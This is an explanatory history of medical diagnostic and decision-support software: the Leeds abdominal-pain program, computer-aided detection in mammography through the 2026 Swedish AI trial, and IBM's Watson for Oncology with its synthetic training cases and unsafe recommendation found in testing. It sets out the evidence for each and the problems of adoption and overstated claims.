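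The Leeds group checked whether different doctors recorded the same finding in the same way, according to *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, Hasman's commentary on the work. The researchers dropped the items that doctors interpreted very differently and wrote exact definitions for the rest. They also tried replacing the counted frequencies with clinicians' own estimates, which would have made surveying patients unnecessary, but the program's performance fell significantly.

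### The first Leeds study

From January to December 1971, de Dombal's team followed patients admitted as emergencies with abdominal pain to one surgical unit at the General Infirmary in Leeds. The team included patients whose pain had begun within the past week and who could give a history. It excluded repeat admissions and one patient whose diagnosis remained in doubt even after an operation, which left 304 patients. Other doctors had already sent many milder cases home, so the results applied to patients on a surgical ward, not to everyone who came to the hospital with a stomach ache.

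The researchers entered the findings that the registrar, a surgeon in training, had recorded on first seeing the patient. They kept the computer's answer from the surgeons so it could not influence treatment. Later they compared each diagnosis with the final one, which usually came from an operation.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| House surgeon, the most junior doctor (266 patients) | 72.2% |
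| Registrar | 77.0% |
| Most senior clinician who saw the patient | 79.6% |
| Computer | 91.8% |

If anything, the comparison was unfair to the computer, because senior clinicians often saw the patient hours after the registrar, when the signs had become clearer. The researchers also counted as failures all 25 cases in which the computer was wrong or gave no answer. Eight of these patients had conditions outside its list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst. In two more cases, the doctors could not agree on the findings, so there was nothing to enter. Excluding these ten cases would have raised the accuracy to 94.9%, but the researchers considered that figure unrealistic because a hospital can't know in advance which patients will have a disease on the list.

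The program's advantage was clearest in appendicitis. It identified 84 of the 85 cases and wrongly suspected appendicitis in six patients with non-specific pain. The senior clinicians identified 75 and wrongly suspected it in 27. Six patients with appendicitis waited more than eight hours for surgery because the clinicians had first diagnosed non-specific pain. The surgeons performed more than twenty unnecessary operations, whereas following the program's diagnoses would have led to six.

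This was a strong result from a carefully run study, but it came from one unit in the developers' own hospital. No surgeon acted on the program's advice, so the reduction in unnecessary operations was hypothetical. De Dombal and his colleagues did not exaggerate the result. They expected the program to be useful in practice in a small percentage of cases, and they compared it to a stethoscope, which a doctor can disregard. They insisted that they had not created "computer diagnosis".

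### Results at other hospitals

Suppose that another hospital has the same mix of diseases as Leeds, but its doctors use the word "tenderness" more loosely. They record it in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 40% of those with non-specific pain (these figures are also invented). A patient with this finding should then score 0.28 × 0.60 = 0.168 for appendicitis and 0.49 × 0.40 = 0.196 for non-specific pain, so the probability of appendicitis is about 46%. A program that still used the Leeds frequencies would print 70%. The surgeon would see appendicitis as the likely diagnosis when non-specific pain was slightly more probable. With two findings of this kind, the program would print 90% when the correct figure was 56%.

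Hasman reports that doctors at different places interpreted the terms differently, and warns that this could make the program dangerous. Hospitals had to train their clinicians in the definitions before they could use the program properly. The starting percentages also varied with local referral habits, which is one of the general causes of poor transfer. In a later trial at Whipps Cross Hospital in London, only 6% of the patients had appendicitis.

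Liu and colleagues collected tests of the Leeds program and worked out its sensitivity and specificity for appendicitis alone.

| Test of the Leeds program | Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972, Leeds, by the developers | 302 | 99% | 96% |
| 1976, another centre, by the developers | 104 | 91% | 99% |
| 1980, another centre, by the developers | 313 | 81% | 78% |
| 1987, another centre, by independent researchers | 77 | 72% | 53% |
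| 1992, another centre, by independent researchers | 1,985 | 63% | 95% |
| 1993, another centre, by independent researchers | about 1,250 | 53% | 90% |

The 1987 test was very small. In the two larger tests that followed, the program missed between a third and a half of appendicitis cases. In the 1992 test, unaided doctors recognised 79% of these cases and the program recognised 63%.

The pattern was similar across 30 tests of programs and scoring systems for abdominal pain. Liu and colleagues compared them using the diagnostic odds ratio, which measures how well a test separates patients with a disease from those without it. The ratio was about eight times higher for tools tested where they were built than for tools tested elsewhere, and three times higher when developers tested their own tool than when outsiders did. These are associations from fairly few studies, and the two effects overlap.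 Even so, they suggest that the first Leeds figures were a poor guide to what another hospital could expect.

### The eight-centre study and the Scottish study

De Dombal's group and its partners then tried the program on a much larger scale. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) covered 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight hospital centres across England. By this time the program ran on desktop machines such as the Apple IIe and compared each patient with 6,000 earlier ones from 13 countries. The researchers compared 4,075 patients seen before the program arrived with 12,662 seen afterwards.

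The first doctor to see the patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before the system was introduced and 65.3% with it. The surgical team's accuracy after tests and consultation rose from 57.9% to 74.2%. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Unnecessary operations fell from 313 to 174 a year. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

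Adams and colleagues recommended wider use in the NHS and estimated that it would save more than £20 million a year in resources, about £5 million of it in direct costs. This was a bold projection from a before-and-after comparison, because doctors may work more carefully when they know researchers are watching, and hospitals may improve for other reasons. Liu and colleagues also objected to pooling the centres' results as if they came from a single study, because the centres had used different protocols and designs.

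Three years later, Sutton reached the opposite conclusion in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989), writing that programs based on Bayes' rule had "no useful role" in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. He tested a Bayesian program called CAD-A on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. It was right in 48% to 59% of cases, depending on the hospital, and an amended version was right in 56% to 62%. The clinicians were right in 65%.

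Liu and colleagues list CAD-A separately from the Leeds program, so the Scottish figures are evidence about the method more than about de Dombal's own software. They calculated from Sutton's results that CAD-A recognised appendicitis about as often as the doctors (81% each), with slightly more false alarms. CAD-A therefore did worse overall than it did on appendicitis, the disease that mattered most to surgeons.

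Both sets of results can be true because the two studies measured different things. Adams and colleagues measured how often doctors were right before and after they received a package of forms, computer advice and, for some doctors, feedback. Sutton measured how often the program was right by itself. A program that is less accurate than a doctor can still help if the doctor ignores its bad suggestions and reconsiders a case when it makes a good one. The forms can also improve doctors' diagnoses, regardless of the computer's advice.

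In the eight-centre study, the program's most probable diagnosis was right in 68.2% of 5,739 cases with a known final diagnosis, much closer to the Scottish result than to the one from 1971. Including the cases that doctors thought too obvious to enter would have raised this to just over 70%. Adams and colleagues attributed the gap between their results and the original ones to the doctors, who were more junior than the Leeds registrars. Inexperienced doctors may well have recorded the findings less accurately, which would have lowered the program's score too, but the study did not separate this from the effect of moving to new hospitals.

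The starting points also differed. The doctors in the eight-centre study reached 65.3% with the system, almost exactly what the Scottish clinicians achieved in Sutton's comparison. The two groups of patients were not matched, so the similarity is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that the package mainly helped inexperienced doctors catch up.

### How much the forms and feedback contributed

Sutton reviewed the field in a second publication from 1989, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*. He accepted that patients' care had improved where hospitals introduced these systems, but he gave most of the credit to the structured forms and some to feedback on how often doctors' diagnoses had been right. He thought future work should concentrate on the forms and feedback and leave the computer aside.

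A form can help by prompting a tired junior doctor to ask every relevant question and by providing a space for the diagnosis. Before the eight-centre study introduced the system, the first doctor had written no diagnosis in 14% of cases, which counted as an error. Afterwards the figure was 2%. Firm but wrong diagnoses also became less common, so better record-keeping did not account for all of the improvement.

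Feedback seems to have mattered at Leeds as well, since clinicians' own accuracy rose while they were receiving it and fell back when it stopped. If they had simply learned to diagnose better, the improvement should have lasted longer. Regular attention to their work seems a likelier cause, and a hospital could provide that without a computer.

One district hospital that adopted the system kept its gains for a decade, which is hard to explain as a burst of enthusiasm during a study. But doctors had to fill in the form to use the program, so we can't tell from the hospital's results how much of the gain came from the computer and how much from the form.

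Adams and colleagues tried to measure the effect of each part of the package by dividing 112 doctors at four of their centres into groups. Initial diagnostic accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with forms alone and reached 64.8% with forms and a computer. When doctors also received feedback, every hospital averaged at least 68%. By this analysis, the forms and the computer contributed about equally.

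A randomised trial at Whipps Cross produced weaker evidence for the computer. Adams and colleagues had argued that randomising patients was unreasonable because the system was meant to change the doctor. The Whipps Cross researchers instead randomised 40 doctors into four groups, who saw 5,193 patients. Liu and colleagues recalculated the results in 2006.

| Help offered to the doctors | Appendicitis cases they recognised at first | Patients they admitted |
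|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 42.8% |
| Forms | 42.4% | 38.2% |
| Forms and the Leeds program | 47.9% | 38.5% |
| Forms, the program and monthly feedback meetings | 45.6% | 34.2% |

Most of the improvement in recognising appendicitis came with the forms. The program added about five percentage points, a very small difference for groups with fewer than 100 appendicitis cases each. Even the difference among all four groups was not statistically significant once the analysis allowed for variation between doctors. The fall in admissions was statistically significant, but the program did not appear to contribute to it, since doctors with forms alone admitted as few patients as those who also had the computer. Rates of burst appendix and unnecessary surgery did not differ significantly, so the trial did not confirm the large reductions reported in 1986.

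The trial may have underestimated the program, because many doctors did not use it. Doctors in the table's second-to-last group ran it in only half of the eligible cases, and had its answer before making their own diagnosis in 39%. The trial was therefore a fair test of what a hospital would gain by installing the program, but a weaker test of how much the advice could help a doctor who always read it. Using evidence up to 2003, Liu and colleagues estimated that a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than a computer program. That range depends heavily on their assumptions, but a checklist costs almost nothing and seems to have provided much of the benefit.

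### Why few hospitals kept the program

Of the 76 doctors in the eight-centre study who answered a survey, 94% thought the system should be more widely available, although 30% said it took too long when they were busy. Hasman puts the time at five minutes per patient on a desktop computer, which would add up to 75 to 100 minutes a day for a doctor who saw 15 to 20 patients.

Hasman also doubted that doctors felt a need for it. He cited a study in an emergency department where junior doctors treating fractures were more than 90% confident of their diagnoses but right in fewer than 60% of them. Doctors that confident are unlikely to spend five minutes on a second opinion. He concluded that hospitals would use such programs widely only when they were part of the system that already stored the patient's data. The lack of such data had also hampered MYCIN.

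In 1987, seven health districts in the North Western region of England began trialling computer-aided diagnosis of abdominal pain, encouraged by good reports from elsewhere. After 12 months, only two still used it in routine patient care. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, interviewed the chief executive, the responsible consultant and clerical staff in each district to find out why.

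They identified three main difficulties. Consultants, the senior doctors, gave the system too little support, and junior doctors had a negative attitude to it. The hospitals in the 1986 study had an advantage here, because each had a project leader, usually a consultant surgeon, who ran the work. The third difficulty was inadequate clerical support. In the 1986 study, research assistants had operated the computer for the doctor in about three out of ten eligible cases, and some centres had paid an average of £3,000 a year for a project assistant.

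## Computer-aided mammography: wide use before proof of benefit, 1998–2026

Compared with the Leeds program, software for reading screening mammograms was easy for clinics in the United States to adopt, because it worked on images they were already taking and insurers paid them extra for using it. By 2008 clinics used it on about three-quarters of the screening mammograms covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. A large study of its use in ordinary practice, published in 2007, had found more false alarms and no clear gain in cancers detected.

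### How the first software worked

The first commercial computer-aided detection product for mammography was the ImageChecker M1000, made by R2 Technology in California. A laser scanned the mammogram film into a computer, which searched the image for possible signs of cancer and displayed it on a monitor with markers over the suspicious spots. According to the *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the radiologist was supposed to finish reading the film before looking at the markers, and then go back to any marked spot that might need a second look.

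FDA (1998) estimated that for every 80 cancers radiologists found at screening, they missed another 20. They had overlooked visible signs in about half of the missed cases, and the signs had looked harmless in the rest. Markers could help mainly with the overlooked cases, which made up about ten in every 100 cancers.

Most of the markers were false. Constance Lehman, a radiologist who later led one of the largest studies of the software, and her colleagues considered an optimistic case. If the software raised cancer detection by 20%, it would reveal about one extra cancer per 1,000 women screened. To find that cancer, radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false markers.

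### The evidence behind the approval

The FDA approved ImageChecker in June 1998, about six months after receiving the application. The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel* reported the FDA advisory panel's unanimous support for the device. The evidence came from R2's own studies of more than 40,000 mammograms. The FDA announced that the device had improved radiologists' detection from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. To achieve that gain, radiologists would have had to catch nearly eight of every ten cancers they had been overlooking, based on the agency's estimate of why cancers were missed.

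Lehman's group later described the early studies as laboratory work that measured how often the software marked cancers on selected mammograms. A mark helps detect a cancer only if the radiologist picks it out from the false marks and calls the woman back. Publicity sometimes left out that step. The Radiological Society of North America headlined a 2004 press release *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate*, but the release described software that, when run on old mammograms, had marked 71% of cancers that two readers had missed.

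Supporters had better evidence from a breast centre in Plano, Texas, where Timothy Freer followed 12,860 women for a year. AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can’t escape CAD-enhanced mammography* reported that the centre found 20% more cancers with the software, without an undue rise in recalls, in which women return for more tests. Freer's radiologists recorded one reading without the software's markers and then another with them. This design can show a benefit more easily than a harm. If radiologists only add findings at the second step, the number of cancers detected can't fall. The study also can't show whether radiologists read less carefully at the first step because they know the software will check their work.

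### Extra payments and rapid adoption

In 2001 radiologists used the software for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. By then Congress had required Medicare to cover it, and Medicare increased its payment in 2002. In March 2003 the fee rose again, to $19.13 per mammogram, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003).

By 2007 a system cost between $50,000 and $175,000, and Medicare paid about $20 extra each time a clinic used one, according to California Healthline. A clinic could therefore recover the purchase price after 2,500 to 8,750 Medicare mammograms, ignoring running costs. Many private insurers also paid.

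*How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) counted Medicare claims. Clinics used the software for 39% of screening mammograms in 2004 and 74% in 2008. In 2008, the rate was 81% in private offices and 70% in hospitals.

The timing suggests that payment mattered, but it was probably not the only cause. Clinics were also replacing film with digital mammography, which made the software easier to run. Radiologists wanted to find more cancers, and nobody had yet tested the software on a large scale in ordinary clinics.

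### Two studies of everyday use

Joshua Fenton, a physician at the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues published the first such test in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2007. They followed 222,135 women who had 429,345 mammograms at 43 facilities in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities began using ImageChecker during that time, so the researchers could compare results there before and after. They used cancer registries to find out which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year of a mammogram.

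Lehman and her colleagues published a larger study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2015. It covered 323,973 women screened with digital mammography between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists read 495,818 of the mammograms with the software and 129,807 without it.

| | 2007 study, before the software | 2007 study, after | 2015 study, without the software | 2015 study, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
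| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recalls | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 | not measured | not measured |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |
| Invasive cancers among them | 2.98 | 2.63 | 3.05 | 2.91 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ among them | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.95 | 1.19 |

In Fenton's study, the increases in recalls and biopsies were far too large to be due to chance. The rise in sensitivity was not statistically significant, since only 156 women screened with the software had cancer. Fenton's group calculated that a proper test of sensitivity would need about 750,000 mammograms. They also compared all 43 facilities, adjusting for differences in patients and radiologists, and found an AUC of 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms*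 (2007) gives their estimate of 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies for each additional cancer detected.

### The defenders' replies

Several specialists defended the software in Ridley (2007), *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*. Andy Smith of Hologic, which by then owned R2, objected that the women at the two kinds of facility differed and that almost none of the conclusions were statistically significant. The first objection somewhat weakens the comparison of all 43 facilities. It applies much less to the before-and-after figures, because the patients and radiologists at the seven facilities changed little. The second objection was wrong about recalls and biopsies, for which the results were statistically significant.

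Stamatia Destounis, a radiologist in Rochester, New York, argued that inexperienced radiologists had still been learning to use the markers. Fenton replied that the seven facilities had used the software for an average of 18 months and that leaving out the first three months at each one did not change the results.

The hardest disagreement was about ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Its share of detected cancers rose from 28% to 37%. Stephen Feig, a radiologist at the University of California, Irvine, considered this a benefit because he expected most such cases to become invasive. Fenton thought many might grow too slowly ever to matter. If so, finding more of them would mean treating women unnecessarily. The ASCO Post describes an analysis of Medicare data that attributed 4,612 additional treatments for the condition to the software. Fenton's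 study did not follow women long enough to count deaths, so it could not settle the question.

Several of the technical objections did not apply to Lehman's study. It was large and used digital images, and the results did not change when the researchers left out each radiologist's first year with the software. The extra recalls of the 2007 study did not reappear, so the defenders may have been right that early versions or inexperience had made the software look worse. But detection did not improve. The software was again associated with finding more ductal carcinoma in situ, this time by a statistically significant margin, but not more invasive cancer.

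Lehman's group also looked at 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and others without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman's group advised caution because this was a subgroup result and the radiologists may have used the software more for difficult mammograms.

Automation bias could explain such a fall. In a reading experiment reported by Patient Care, radiologists reading without the software recognised 37.4% of the cancers it had not marked, but only 30.1% of them when its marks were visible. For cancers it did mark, their sensitivity barely changed, from 82.7% to 83.1%. Carl D'Orsi, a co-author of the 2007 study who also advised R2 and owned shares in it, warned radiologists against dropping a suspicion because the software had not marked the spot.

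The best evidence for the older software came from England, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a randomised trial of 31,057 women, most of whose mammograms were read both by two radiologists and by one radiologist with the software. Two radiologists detected 199 of 227 cancers, and one radiologist with the software detected 198. The recall rate was slightly higher with the software, at 3.9% against 3.4%. These results could reasonably have appealed to an English programme short of radiologists. But the trial did not directly compare one radiologist with the software against one without it, which was the relevant comparison for most American clinics because they already used only one reader.

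### The end of the separate fee

The studies had little visible effect on use. Radiology Business reported that 91.4% of digital mammography facilities had the software in 2008 and 92.3% in 2016. Lehman's group estimated that Americans were paying more than $400 million a year for it. In a commentary on the group's study, Fenton called for Medicare to stop covering the software (excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, 2015).

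The separate billing codes ended on 1 January 2017, according to a notice to doctors from EmblemHealth (2016), a New York insurer. New codes covered the mammogram and the software together. *CPT 2017 Radiology Code Changes* (2017), an article in the American Medical Association's coding journal, *CPT Assistant*, explains that the association was combining codes for procedures that doctors performed together at least 75% of the time. The extra fee ended because the software had become routine. An earlier article in the journal, *Reporting Mammography Services* (2016), called mammography with the software the "current standard of care".

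### The Swedish randomised trial

By then developers were building new software on deep learning. The older programs mostly looked for features that engineers had specified, although SPIE's *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography* notes that ImageChecker also contained a neural network. A deep-learning program learns from very large numbers of past mammograms which patterns are associated with cancer.

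Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the main results of a Swedish trial of one such program, Transpara, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

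| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Some are cancers that the radiologists missed, and others grow quickly after a clear mammogram. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. There were 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. AI-supported reading therefore passed, but the trial did not establish that it prevents interval cancers. ecancer overstated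 the result by reporting the 12% as a reduction that the trial had found.

The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because the published rates imply about 75 more cancers detected at screening in the AI group but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the improvement came from cancers that would not have surfaced within the two years of follow-up. Finding them early may save lives, or some of them might never have caused trouble, which was also the dispute in 2007. The evidence is more encouraging this time. The expert panel paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The trial has not shown whether fewer women die.

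### Why the Swedish result was better

Better technology is one likely reason, but no one ran ImageChecker in the Swedish trial, so how much the technology contributed is unknown. The software was also used differently. ImageChecker added markers to every mammogram, which gave the radiologist more to check. Transpara's scores let the clinics drop the second reading for roughly nine mammograms in ten and reserve it for the women at highest risk. The English trial suggests that how the software is used matters, because even the older software did well when it replaced a second reader.

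Randomisation also made the Swedish result easier to trust. Fenton and Lehman had to adjust for differences between women screened with and without the software, and critics could always suggest a difference they had missed. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI support and followed both groups for cancers that appeared later.

American clinics can't assume the same benefit. Swedish radiologists recalled only about 2% of women, compared with 9% to 13% in the American studies, and the trial's comparison group had two readers for each mammogram. A study in South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, is closer to American practice. It found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without, with no significant change in recalls, but it did not randomise the women. A German study of 463,094 women, also not randomised, found 6.7 cancers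 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

The software has also changed since the trial, which used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared this version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%.

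## Watson for Oncology, 2011–2022

Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for cancer patients. IBM began selling it in the mid-2010s and, by its own count, 230 hospitals worldwide used it in 2018. By then doctors had published many comparisons of Watson's advice with their own, but no trial had shown that patients did better when their doctors used Watson.

### From a quiz show to the cancer clinic

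In 2011 an IBM computer called Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, at their own game. The software had to interpret clues in ordinary English, generate possible answers and choose among them. IBM believed that the same technology, DeepQA, could help doctors diagnose cancers and find the best therapy for each patient, according to Current Analysis' *IBM Sells Watson Health* (2022).

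Cancer doctors needed to keep up with new research, and a system that could read quickly might help them. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) cites research showing that physicians have only 4.6 hours a week to keep up with new knowledge. But unlike a quiz clue, which has one agreed answer that the producers know in advance, a case of advanced cancer may have several reasonable treatments, and nobody finds out how the patient would have fared on the others.

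IBM also needed a new business. By 2017 its revenue had fallen for 21 quarters in a row, and it estimated that the health care market was worth $200 billion. It employed 7,000 people in its Watson Health division and advertised Watson with celebrities such as Serena Williams and Bob Dylan.

In 2012 IBM signed agreements with two leading cancer hospitals. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained the product that became Watson for Oncology. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston used Watson to build its own system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, which never went into routine use. IBM treated the two systems as separate projects, and evidence about one mostly doesn't apply to the other.

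### How the system chose a treatment

A doctor or nurse first entered the facts of the case into Watson. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) lists what one hospital entered, including age, medical history, the stage of the cancer, earlier chemotherapy, gene mutations in the tumour and the number of lymph nodes examined. Watson could extract some of this from written records, but a clinician had to verify it. Staff typed everything in at hospitals that had not linked Watson to their records. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, this took a nurse about 90 minutes a week, and she then clicked a button labelled "Ask Watson".

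The system then listed treatments as "recommended" (green), "for consideration" (orange) or "not recommended" (red). It displayed them beside journal articles and figures such as survival rates. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought.

Watson's ranking came from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, who had taught the system which treatment to prefer for which kind of patient, though many users assumed that Watson had worked it out from the articles. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, which reprints a 2017 investigation by the health news outlet STAT, describes one training session. Five IBM engineers sat across a table from three oncologists and asked what Watson should recommend for bladder cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said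 that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist, pointed out that they did not have a randomised trial to support every decision and that it was hard to know without evidence whether a treatment belonged in green, but they still had to choose a colour.

A green label could therefore reflect a large trial or the opinion of a few specialists in New York. Watson learned which treatments the hospital's doctors preferred, but its training did not include what happened to patients afterwards, such as how long they lived.

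Watson for Oncology resembled the expert systems of the 1970s more than its advertising suggested. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as a knowledge-based system with limited machine learning. It was less open than MYCIN, though, because IBM kept the scoring method confidential and doctors could not ask for the reasoning. Taewoo Kang, a breast surgeon in Busan, South Korea, found that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, although he normally used taxanes only when it had. The study Watson displayed in support was about patients whose cancer had spread to the nodes, and Kang could not find out why the system had applied it to his patients.

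### Training on invented patients

Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors trained Watson mostly on "synthetic" cases, which they had made up. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) made this public. The documents were two slide presentations from June and July 2017 by Andrew Norden, an oncologist and then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health. They listed the number of training cases for eight cancers, from 635 for lung cancer to 106 for ovarian cancer. One or two doctors had supplied the recommendations for each cancer. Norden criticised the small number of cases, which the team had chosen without consulting statisticians.

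Memorial Sloan Kettering defended the use of synthetic cases. Its doctors had started with records of real patients in 2014, but IBM decided that synthetic cases would work better. Old records reflect old treatment standards, and each contains only the treatment that the patient received. With a synthetic case, doctors can state what they would do now and rank several options.

This is a reasonable argument for a program meant to pass on expert opinion, and some outside specialists agreed that such cases could work if they represented real patients. Jonathan Chen of Stanford University said he would want that checked. But synthetic cases can't reveal anything that the doctors who wrote them don't already know, and IBM was promising new insight from large amounts of data. In February 2017 IBM's website described Watson for Oncology as analysing patients against "thousands of historical cases".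 In 2018 John Kelly, a senior vice president, said at an IBM event that Watson had taken in all of Memorial Sloan Kettering's historic patients and results.

Customers repeated similar claims. The medical director of thoracic oncology at Jupiter told patients that Watson was like "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey hospital group, thought Watson's database showed how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and what had worked best. Neither description matched the product that IBM sold. Deborah DiSanzo, the general manager of IBM's Watson Health, told STAT that the amount of data removed any bias from the training. IBM later said that she had meant Watson in general.

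### The Oncology Expert Advisor at MD Anderson

MD Anderson wanted a tool that would read its patients' records along with the medical literature, help oncologists elsewhere provide the standard of care available in Houston, and match patients with clinical trials. In announcing the project, MD Anderson (2013) emphasised the value of notes and test results that doctors had written as free text, which ordinary databases could not easily use. The Texas Tribune (2013) reported that the project was part of the hospital's Moon Shots Program.

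The hospital also had commercial aims. Dinsmore's *More Trainwreck Thoughts* quotes a contract clause under which MD Anderson would pay IBM about a third of the value it derived from a working system, and at least $450,000 a month.

The work began in June 2012 with one group of blood disorders, myelodysplastic syndromes. MD Anderson later added five types of leukaemia and then lung cancer, and it extended IBM's contract, initially worth $2.4 million, 12 times. By the end of August 2016 the hospital had paid outside firms $62.1 million, including about $39 million to IBM and $23 million to the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers, hired to write a business plan. Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* gives the total, which excludes the hospital's staff time and other internal costs.

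IBM stopped supporting the pilot system on 1 September 2016. The agreement between the two sides stated that the system was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use" and prohibited its use in treatment except for testing.

In January 2017, auditors from the University of Texas System, to which the hospital belongs, published a review finding that the hospital had paid invoices whether or not the contractors had delivered the work. Fierce Biotech reported that six of the seven service agreements had not gone through competitive bidding and that fees were repeatedly set just below the threshold for governing board approval. The project had bypassed the hospital's information technology department. It had also spent donations before they arrived, leaving a deficit of $11.59 million, according to Ars Technica.

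Lynda Chin, the scientist who had led the project until 2015, rejected much of this in Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*. She called the project an experiment, not subject to the rules for ordinary computer purchases, and said that the heads of the technology department had attended its weekly meetings. She also said that the contractors had delivered, although not always what a contract had specified 18 months earlier. William McRaven, the university's chancellor, partly agreed. He said, in a response quoted by CIO, that goals inevitably shift in research, but he added that the incomplete records made it impossible to tell whether the contractors had met the revised goals.

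IBM defended Watson by saying that the auditors had assessed purchasing and not the technology. This is correct, because they had expressly declined to judge the system's scientific basis or abilities. But in a statement reproduced in *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*, IBM also said that, according to the audit, Watson had reached 90% accuracy in lung cancer. The auditors had only recorded what the hospital's oncology staff told them about an internal pilot, and the same staff had said that the system needed significant updating before further testing. The audit provides no evidence that the Oncology Expert Advisor gave bad advice and little evidence that its advice was good.

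The reasons for the project's collapse are still in dispute. In 2016 MD Anderson replaced its electronic records software, and nobody adapted Watson to the new system, so Watson could not receive current patient data. The software change explains why restarting the pilots would have been expensive, but not why no other hospital had tried the tool after four years. Chin told the auditors that partner hospitals lacked interest and that security reviews took too long. She later told STAT that the biggest obstacle was the shortage of data, because even 10,000 patients with lung cancer were too few to reveal which subgroups respond to which drugs. Dinsmore argues that the team knew from the start how much data it had, and concludes that nobody wanted the product. He may be right about the partners, but he is inferring their motives from the audit and press reports.

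### The bevacizumab case and the internal documents

Watson for Oncology reached far more hospitals, so its errors mattered more. Norden reported in his presentations that IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab, a drug that can cause fatal bleeding, for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and severe bleeding. Under the drug's label, which carries the strongest type of American drug warning, doctors should not give it to patients who are bleeding seriously.

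Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed this recommendation had come up when IBM was testing the system and that no real patient had received it. IBM instead said that it had released 11 new versions in the past year in response to feedback, research and new treatments, and that these included national guidelines for several cancers.

If the hospital was right, the test caught a dangerous error as intended, and STAT found no mention in the documents of any patient being harmed. An oncologist would probably have noticed the bleeding and rejected the advice, but some hospitals bought Watson because they had no oncologist. A hospital in Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia, had no cancer specialists on staff, and its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. These doctors, who had the most to gain from expert advice, were also the least able to recognise a mistake in it.

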